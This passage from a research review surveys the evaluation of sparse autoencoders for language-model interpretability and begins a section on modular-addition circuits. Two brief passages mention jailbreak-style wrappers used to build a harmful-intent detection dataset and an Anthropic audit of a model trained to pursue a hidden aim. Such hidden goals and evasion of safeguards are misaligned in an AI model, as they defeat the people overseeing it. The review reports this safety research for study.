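| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both jobs from examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Learns to classify activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | Counts the words in a text | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, original latent | Uses the latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
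| SAE, latent chosen with labels | Uses the latent that best separates the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from unreliable latent descriptions. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the average score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE often had a latent that tracked the concept, but a different latent had the matching description. Even with this change, the SAEs only did about as well as a method using word counts. The texts with the concept came from a different model than those without it, which may have made detection easier for every method.

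Choosing a better latent for detection did not improve steering. The linear probe was also good at detection but poor at steering, so recognizing a concept and controlling it seem to require different directions. Prompting beat the original SAE latents in 94.5% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Wu and colleagues had a stake in the results because they developed ReFT-r1, but the most damaging comparisons for SAEs were with prompting and difference in means, which they did not develop.

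They acknowledged that better descriptions might help SAEs, and later work supports this. In May 2026, 16 months after the original result, Jørgensen and Hansen offered a "partial rebuttal" in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled data to select and describe the latents, SAEs steered nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark, a large improvement. But LoRA had scored well below prompting, and selecting latents with labels gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, that they learn without labels.

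### 113 datasets and a stronger baseline

In February 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for harder conditions in which SAEs might have an advantage (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*). A linear probe on raw activations has thousands of weights to fit, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE latents should be less prone to this, so it might do better when examples are scarce, labels are wrong or the test data differ from the training data.

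"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained on raw activations, using 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks included deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether an athlete played basketball, and whether one sentence followed from another. The researchers ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, recorded the activation at the last token and passed it through an SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on those. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network.

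With so many methods, it would be easy to find an SAE that did well on the test data by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each dataset using separate validation data, as someone building a real detector would have to. They did this first with only the five baselines, then with SAE probes added, and compared the test scores. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

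Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes under harder conditions. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any setting. The probes also did not beat logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and they often did worse on eight datasets with altered test data.

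In one of those failures, a latent's plausible description was misleading. The latent was described as responding to mentions of living rooms, and it scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English text but 0.64 on French translations. Further checks showed that it responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the difference was small compared with the spread in results and not statistically significant. Recent designs had lower reconstruction errors, but this brought no clear gain in probing.

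The group had been more optimistic a few months earlier. In a post about the same project, based on a two-week research sprint and just over 60 datasets, they reported that SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time across different amounts of training data, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. The advantage seemed even greater when labels were wrong. They recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but reversed that conclusion in the full paper.

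Kantamneni and colleagues also revised their view of the results they had found most exciting, in which SAEs exposed faults in datasets. One dataset contained text by people and by ChatGPT, and the best latent for telling the two apart scored 0.82. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent helped identify sentences that appeared to be mislabelled. A majority vote of three language models later differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. But when Kantamneni and colleagues examined the logistic regression probes closely, they found the same faults in both datasets. The single SAE latent was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

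This paper also contradicted a more specific claim, made in October 2024 by Bricken and others at Anthropic, that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse related to biology. Bricken and colleagues had summarized each prompt by taking the maximum value of each latent across its tokens, and had done the same with the raw activations for their baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this is a poor way to summarize raw activations, because their individual dimensions have no particular meaning.

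They tested this on 60 of their datasets. When SAE probes and baselines both used only the last token, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. Taking maxima across the prompt raised the SAE probes' win rate to 19.6%. When the baselines could also use the whole prompt, through a probe that learned which tokens to attend to, the rate fell to 8.7%. The lag for this claim was only four months. The later result qualifies the claim rather than refuting it, because the original dataset was not public and may have been one of the few on which SAEs do have an advantage.

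### The March 2025 post

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had meanwhile run its own comparison. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that they had invested heavily in SAEs without knowing how well SAEs worked, because they had no ground truth to check against. They no longer thought that current SAEs captured a model's true set of concepts, and were unsure whether such a set existed. But an imperfect tool can still help people find out whether a model is deceiving them. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with such ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible.

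The researchers looked for a task that people cared about, that had an objective score, and that could be described without mentioning interpretability. It would have been an encouraging sign if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had even come close to a good baseline while working in a clearly different way.

The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful examples came from a benchmark of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. To make the task harder, the team surrounded some harmful requests with text designed to get past a model's safeguards and turned others into harmless exercises on the wording of the request. There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The team used another 3,850 examples, drawn from different datasets and altered in different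 ways, to test whether a probe still worked on unfamiliar prompts.

The team expected an ordinary linear probe to do best on familiar data, because it learns directly from the labels. They expected a probe based on a few SAE latents to do better on unfamiliar data, for the same reason as Kantamneni and colleagues. But the ordinary probe was almost perfect on both, scoring 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

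No single latent could match this, or even fit the training data properly. Probes that combined several latents did much better, and using five closed most of the gap. With about 20 latents, a probe could classify familiar prompts nearly perfectly but was still distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted.

They considered whether their SAEs had missed features that matter in chat, because the original Gemma Scope SAEs for this model had been trained on web text formatted as prompts rather than on the model's own conversations. The team tried both retraining the SAEs from scratch on conversations and training the existing ones further. Each approach closed roughly half the gap to the ordinary probe.

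The team also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, so that the probe could use everything the SAE had preserved rather than only a few latents. This probe scored less than 0.001 lower than a probe on the original activations on the training data, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts. Extra training on conversations reduced the second gap to 0.039. The SAE's reconstruction had therefore lost some information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts, even before the team selected any latents.

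### Why the latents might have failed

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations. One is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. That would seriously limit the use of SAEs for isolating such concepts. Another is that harmful intent may be a vague idea that depends on the labelers' values, though it would then be surprising that an ordinary probe works so well on new datasets.

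Alternatively, harmful intent may be a simple combination of concepts that these SAEs learned poorly or not at all. The loss in the reconstruction gives this explanation some support, and better training might fix the problem. The SAEs may also have represented accidental patterns in the data just as well as the real signs of harmful intent, in which case restricting a probe to a few latents would not have made it more likely to use the real signs. The team guessed that several of these explanations were partly right.

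They decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, and thought the field had probably invested too much in it. They did not expect SAEs to be a "game-changer" soon, and thought it plausible that they never would be. But they denied that SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them, and said they had not permanently given up on SAEs themselves. They still expected the method to help in some situations, such as investigating puzzling behaviour in a model. They also declined to predict which faults future SAEs would have, because it is hard to tell a fundamental problem from one that can be fixed.

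The team would not have changed its priorities because of the harmful-intent result alone. It also cited the papers on unlearning, steering and probing, and the small number of successes. In one success, Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in its code, but the team considered this a rather narrow case. The negative studies were not entirely independent, because Conmy had co-written the unlearning paper, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda had co-written the probing paper. Of the studies that compared SAEs with simpler methods on steering, unlearning and probing, only AxBench came from a separate group. But the three researchers had put years of work into SAEs and had good reason to hope for a better result.

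In the discussion of the post, Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not really test SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE had divided the activations perfectly into meaningful concepts, a probe based on a few of them might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. The experiment would then have tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he had not seen strong reasons to expect that. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents' descriptions and decide which latents the probe should use or ignore.

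Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this, using a language model to rank latents by their relevance to the task. Using only the most relevant latent improved results on unfamiliar data for two of the three tasks they examined, but recovered only a small part of the lost performance. Smith and colleagues had already conceded a version of Marks's point, writing that they had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. Still, a member of the team replied to Marks that people need to detect harmful intent, so if a linear probe can find it and SAEs can't, this counts against SAEs whatever the reason.

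### Finding what nobody specified

Smith and colleagues found one practical use for their SAEs, which was exposing flaws in their data. Early in the project, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences in formatting, and doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. The correction also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts, so the final comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed.

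Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) built a general argument on cases like this in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. In unlearning, steering and concept detection, someone specifies a concept and the method has to act on it. Many methods do this well, because a person can describe the concept in a prompt or collect examples of it. An SAE is at a disadvantage because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. But someone who wants to find out which concepts matter has no specific concept to put in a prompt, and an SAE can supply a long list of candidates.

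Their main example is a procedure by Movva and colleagues for generating hypotheses from a collection of texts, each with a number attached, such as news headlines and how many readers clicked on them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the procedure in three steps. First, an SAE converts a numerical representation of each text into a few active latents. Next, a statistical method such as LASSO, a regression that sets most of its weights to zero, selects the latents that best predict the number. Finally, a language model compares texts that strongly activate a selected latent with texts that do not activate it, and describes the difference. The result might be a hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks.

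An unreliable latent matters less in this procedure because researchers no longer need it once they have a hypothesis in words. They can label which headlines mention protest themselves, or have a language model do it, and check whether those headlines get more clicks. By contrast, a detector based on a latent fails if the latent misses half of all harmful requests.

Peng and colleagues report that the procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, including prompting and topic models, and that people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. SAE research had long lacked such comparisons with baselines, but Movva worked on both the procedure and the argument for it. Peng and colleagues don't claim that the distinction explains everything. They mention later studies in which SAEs did better at acting on known concepts, and acknowledge that someone could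 accept the distinction but consider such tasks more important.

More seriously, simpler methods have sometimes been just as good at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues eventually used logistic regression to find both the full stops in the ChatGPT texts and the mislabelled sentences, neither of which was known in advance. They still saw a practical advantage in SAEs, because public websites already offer descriptions of the latents. An SAE can also separate several patterns in a dataset, whereas an ordinary probe combines what it learns into one direction.

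In March 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the aim was. Three teams found the aim, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. Marks, who had worked on the experiment, later acknowledged that searching the data by meaning had been a good baseline. He thought this was weaker evidence against SAEs in particular than against the need for interpretability in such tasks, because people could understand the training data more easily than he had expected.

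SAEs may still have an advantage for questions about the model itself rather than its training data. Peng and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active after the model had written a first line ending in "grab it" but before it began the second. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and Lindsey and colleagues did further experiments to confirm it. A researcher could have guessed that models plan ahead and trained a probe to look for it, but would first have had to think of the right words.

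### Gemma Scope 2 and work in 2026

Google DeepMind kept releasing SAEs for other researchers after it had moved its own work away from them. In December 2025 it released a second collection, for its Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the collection covers every layer of all ten models, which come in five sizes, each with a base and a chat version. It also includes transcoders, similar networks that predict a model component's output instead of reconstructing its activations.

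The new collection addresses some of the problems the team had reported in March. The SAEs for chat models have extra training for chat. Latents that are active on a large share of tokens had often been hard to interpret, and a change to the sparsity penalty discourages them. The announcement suggests using the SAEs to find, and steer with, latents connected to a model's behavioural traits. It also says basic research on SAEs remains a low priority. AxBench had tested only the first collection, so its scores do not show how well the new SAEs steer.

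Much of the new work with SAEs uses them to study text. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used them to compare how chatbots reply. One hypothesis they generated was that Grok-4 asks users for more context or detail more often than GPT-5 does. Two of their co-authors, Smith and Nanda, had also worked on the March post. In economics and the social sciences, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes using SAEs to generate many hypotheses and then testing them together. The method in the 2026 paper on conditional hypothesis generation lets researchers account for other variables when they select latents, so that they don't choose a concept merely because it accompanies something they already know about.

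*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) returns to the problem of telling human from machine writing and reports that linguistic cues found with SAEs make strong classifiers. Because the cues are expressed in words, a person can inspect what a detector relies on. This matters because a detector based on the full stops in the earlier dataset would also have scored well, but would have failed on any text copied without its last character.

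## Whether sparse autoencoder features belong to the model

Using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to explain a language model depends on the SAE's latents matching something the model uses. A text detector built with an SAE doesn't depend on this, because people can check it on new text. Early SAE papers called the latents "features" but mostly left open whether the model used them. From September 2024, some researchers tested whether latents behave as the model's own features should, for example by being active whenever the property they seem to represent is present. Others replaced parts of the model or the SAE with random numbers, as in the 2018 tests of saliency maps, and checked whether the usual scores fell.

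### A latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption* (September 2024), studied the first letter of each token, a property for which they knew every right answer. They found latents that seemed to respond to words beginning with a certain letter but were inactive on some of them. For example, one latent for words starting with S was inactive on "short". A more specific latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction also carried the first-letter information, a pattern they called feature absorption.

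Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). "Snake" produces the activation (1, 0), and "short" produces (1, 1) because it also starts with S. An SAE with one latent for each feature activates both latents for "short", with a total strength of 2. If the "short" latent instead points along (1, 1)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of 1.41, while the S latent stays at zero. Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.14. An encoder direction of (1, −1) gives the S latent a strength of 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short".

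This fault is hard to see from the texts on which a latent is active, since nearly all of them would contain words starting with S. It shows up only in the words starting with S on which the latent is inactive. Templeton and colleagues had not measured this kind of error in Claude 3 Sonnet. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not solve the problem.

### Other seeds and larger dictionaries

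If an SAE finds the model's own units, a second SAE trained from a different random seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in January 2025, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one component of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and the SAEs shared only about 30% of their latents. The older design with a sparsity penalty was more stable than TopK, a newer design that keeps the $k$ strongest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations, but does not give a complete and universal list of the features the model uses.

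Despite the low overlap, the unshared latents could still correspond to real features. A model might have many more features than the SAE has latents, so each training run may find a different subset. But a researcher who reports that a model "has" a certain feature may be describing one that a second run would not have found.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (February 2025), Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been incomplete, while others could replace similar latents that it already had. The researchers also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that stood for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so a large SAE could contain latents that were not basic units.

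The absorption experiments came 12 months after September 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues reported readable latents in language models. They came 21 months after Conjecture's report of December 2022, but Conjecture had already warned in that report that SAEs of different sizes often disagreed. These results also contradict a stronger claim than most of the original papers had made.

### SAEs trained on untrained transformers

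A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on its activations cannot reveal anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues used such networks as a comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each. Two of these were the trained model and the model before training. In two more, they replaced either all the trained weights, or all except the input and output token vectors, with random numbers of the same average size and spread. The control kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

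For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on sample texts. It then read texts with certain tokens marked and judged which marks correctly showed where the latent was active. The trained and random models scored similarly, and the control scored much lower. Reconstruction measures followed broadly the same pattern. The automated score therefore reflected regularities in the text but did not show whether a model had learned from them.

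One possible reason is that text is already made of many properties, few of which are present at once. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of mostly zero properties and $D$ gives each one a direction, a layer with random weights $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The sparse list $z$ stays the same even though the directions change, so an SAE can still find it. In a small simulation, a random network with a non-linear layer seemed to separate the properties more clearly. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in real transformers.

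They also found a difference that the scores did not show. For each latent, they measured how widely its activity was spread across tokens, using the entropy $H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$, where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the total activity. A latent that responds only to "bridge" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers. In random models it tended to stay low, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A description such as "the word bridge" is easy to write and verify, and the automated score does not penalize a latent for being simple.

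This agrees with what Bricken and colleagues had seen 15 months earlier, when they shuffled a model's weights and found mostly single-token latents. Bricken and colleagues had read the latents themselves, while Heap and colleagues relied on an automated score for their main comparison. In a forum discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter relayed replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others, who thought the results were valid but partly due to the scoring procedure. Heap and colleagues later changed the title to refer to the scores, and the paper appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Its abstract limits the similarity to "many settings".

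### Known features and frozen SAEs

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) randomized the SAE instead of the model. Five months earlier, the same researchers had proposed their own SAE design, which was meant to find basic features.

They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true of language models, a typical SAE reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. The recovered features were the common ones, which probably account for most of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the rest.

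Recovery of known features depended heavily on the SAE design, so the general claim that SAEs fail to recover them is too broad. TopK recovered up to 43% of the features in this setting, compared with 7% to 9% for the other three designs. In a simpler setting where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. Korznikov and colleagues also ran a more structured artificial test, in which some features occur only together with others, and TopK again came closest to the true directions.

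For real activations there is no list of true features, so the researchers compared trained SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's output direction is random and never changes, but the encoder still learns when to activate it.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
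- In the frozen encoder, a random rule determines how strongly each latent responds, and only the decoder learns.

They used three tests. In the readability test, which is similar to the one for random transformers, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The probing test looks for the latent that best separates texts with a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from texts without it. The editing test, RAVEL, swaps latent values between, for example, Paris and Tokyo to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Its score averages how often the intended answer changes and how often the other answers stay the same.

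In the paper's headline comparison, the frozen versions score 0.87 on readability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, while fully trained SAEs score 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. No single frozen version achieved all three frozen scores. The table gives detailed results for one design, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of activations rather than for each activation. The SAEs used activations from the middle of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with about 160 latents active at a time.

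| Version | Variance reproduced | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder came close to the trained autoencoder in probing but not in editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. All three baselines fell further behind when the probe could use five latents. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. That would explain how a random encoder can score 0.638 in probing, where guessing would score 0.50.

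### Whether the SAEs or the scores failed

A frozen SAE may match a trained one because training teaches an SAE very little, or because the tests fail to detect what it learns. Also, an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn when each latent should be active, which is what the readability test examines. Freezing the encoder instead removes this kind of learning, and only about 30% of latents then scored above 0.7 for readability. Some of those were surprisingly abstract, such as one for the names of sports teams.

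The soft-frozen decoder also has room to learn directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 latents being able to point exactly along a given feature is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. But a latent does not have to point exactly along a feature to be useful. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction $r$ is nearly at right angles to any given feature $y$, and the rule allows the latent to move to

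$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,y$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. That would not count as recovery in the artificial test, but it is far more than a random direction would have. The researchers chose the limit of 0.8 because ordinary SAEs seemed to learn in a similar way. After 5% of one training run, the SAE already reproduced 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions were still close to where they had started.

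The editing scores are less informative in the other two places the researchers tested. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it never produces the intended answer but always leaves the other answers unchanged. In a later layer of the same Gemma model, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the soft-frozen one 0.509. In Llama 3 8B, they scored 0.533 and 0.519. The two SAEs' scores are close largely because neither could edit the facts.

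The TopK results are the strongest reason to suspect the tests. TopK recovered nearly all the known features in the simple artificial setting, yet its frozen versions were also competitive with the trained one on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its success on artificial data does not carry over to real models. Alternatively, TopK may recover many real features that the tests do not detect. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

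The researchers later narrowed their conclusion. The preprint abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ends by suggesting that SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract published for ICML 2026, under the same title, states that three of the four designs recovered few features and concludes that current measures cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful ones. The paper now offers the frozen versions as a routine comparison for new designs, and recommends looking at the gap on each test instead of giving a single pass or fail. No full rebuttal seems to have been published. Later work has tended to cite the paper for the narrower point that good reconstruction can make latents look better than they are.

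### An audit of SAEBench

The readability, probing and editing tests all come from SAEBench, a collection of SAE evaluations that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. It measures several things a good SAE should make possible, and researchers use it to decide whether a new design improves on an old one. Some of its tests diagnose particular faults, such as absorption, and others are meant to measure general quality.

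In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of the general tests. One covers readability and one covers editing. Two use probing, one with five datasets and the other, sae-probes, with the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled. The last two remove latents and measure the effect on a classifier. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents linked to gender are set to zero. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing the latents for one profession harms the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for others.

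Chanin, also first author on the absorption paper, ran every test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, two single scores must differ by about $3.93s$ before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Editing (RAVEL), overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
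| Readability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the threshold is nearly as large as the score. The figures are also a rough guide to the noise in the frozen SAE results, although they come from a different SAE. The probing gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is within the noise of a single comparison, so the test could have missed a small real advantage for trained SAEs. The readability gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is larger than the noise, so training may well help a little there.

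A sensible score should also rise as an SAE trains. Chanin scored four SAEs at 28 points in training and found that SCR and TPP with 500 latents removed fell, so choosing an SAE by these scores would favor one that had hardly been trained. When he compared four variants of one design, with three training runs of each, only seven of 34 measures reliably told the variants apart, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several popular measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. Rankings from different measures agreed moderately when the SAEs were very different (an average rank correlation of 0.44), but hardly at all when they were similar (0.08).

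Chanin points out that a test with low noise could still consistently measure the wrong thing. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered those features. SCR scores became negatively correlated with true quality when the test removed many latents. He advises against using SCR or TPP, and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six tests, though it also has trouble separating variants of one design. The readability and editing tests need real language, so he could not check them against known features. These are two of the three tests that the frozen SAEs did well on, and it is still unknown whether a higher score on them means a better SAE.

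### Repairs

Several new designs are meant to reduce absorption or the number of latents that combine several concepts. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, contain nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activation on its own. This should make a general latent such as "starts with S" less likely to stay inactive where a more specific latent is active. But in the structured artificial test that Korznikov and colleagues used, the Matryoshka SAE matched the true directions less well than the other three designs. With 100 latents active, its average similarity to the true directions was 0.375, compared with 0.825 for TopK. Korznikov and colleagues used the settings from their own experiments, which may not have suited the Matryoshka SAE.

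In September, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) described a different weakness of TopK in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They paraphrased texts and measured how often latents active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. In GPT-2, common latents nearly always did. For rare latents, the share fell from 65.0% in a small SAE to 58.5% in one with four times as many latents and a higher limit on how many could be active.

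When they varied the two factors separately, the number of latents made little difference. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 active latents lowered the share for rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7% and reduced the reconstruction error. Suppose the limit is two and the three strongest latents score 5.00, 2.01 and 2.00. A paraphrase that changes the last two scores by 0.01 can reverse their order, so the second latent drops out though its score has barely fallen. With a limit of 128, the scores on either side of the cutoff differed by less than 0.01 in 54% of the examples, compared with 10% at a limit of 32. Active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out after 94.1% of paraphrases, and those farthest from it after 0.6%.

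The repair adds a term to the training loss that keeps latents that were active on the original text ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts that Huang and colleagues had not used to develop the method, the share of rare latents that stayed active rose by 8.83 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction. Some rare latents may represent a particular wording, and those should switch off when the wording changes. The model also may not use a latent that stays active after paraphrasing, because an SAE trained on paraphrases can learn what they have in common from the activations alone.

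## Other interpretability claims with datable revisions, 2021 to 2026

Saliency maps, attention weights, causal tracing, contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders are well known partly because people argued about them, and five cases are a narrow basis for judging how long revisions take. Seven more claims, made between 2021 and 2024, have revisions that can be dated to the month. They are easy to find because later papers name the earlier claim as their target, often in the title. Untested claims and most claims that passed a test have no such later paper, so these cases can't show how often interpretability claims fail. Two of the seven concern small networks that do arithmetic, where the right answers are known and researchers can try every possible input.

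### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 gives 1. In January 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, claimed to have fully worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. It then adds the angles of the two inputs by multiplying their coordinates:

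$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

A similar identity gives the sine. The score for each possible answer $c$ is $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. The network did this at five frequencies at once, and a weighted sum of the five waves explained 95% of the variation in its scores. Erasing all frequencies except these five from the output reduced the loss by 70%, while erasing any one of the five increased it significantly.

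In June, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that similar networks can use a different algorithm. They called the first one the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates, which gives a point inside the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

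The line from the centre through this midpoint indicates the sum, and the network can read it off using absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The scores are then

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

On an ordinary clock face with 12 numbers and one circle, four pairs that add up to 4 get these scores for the correct answer:

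| Inputs | Distance apart | Clock score for 4 | Pizza score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 11 and 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the first three rows, both algorithms give 4 the highest score, so both answer 4. In the last row, the two inputs are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and the Pizza gives every answer a score of zero. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks to add modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite. The networks also combined several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. Their example Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. The complete network was always right, like the Clock network, so no one could tell the two apart by checking their answers.

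Zhong and colleagues therefore measured two other properties. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs whose two inputs are the same distance apart, divided by the spread among all pairs. It is low if distance explains most of the variation, as in the last column of the table. It was 0.17 for a network whose attention was held constant and 0.85 for an ordinary transformer. Gradient symmetricity compares how sensitive a score is to each of the two inputs. An average is equally sensitive to both, but a product $xy$ has sensitivity $y$ to $x$ and $x$ to $y$. The two gradients had a cosine similarity of 99.37% in the constant-attention network and 33.36% in the ordinary one.

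A good fit to the Clock formula would have been weaker evidence. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the Pizza network, the Clock formula still explained about 75% of the variation in its scores, while the Pizza formula explained 99%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, the 75% fit might have seemed a fair confirmation of the Clock formula.

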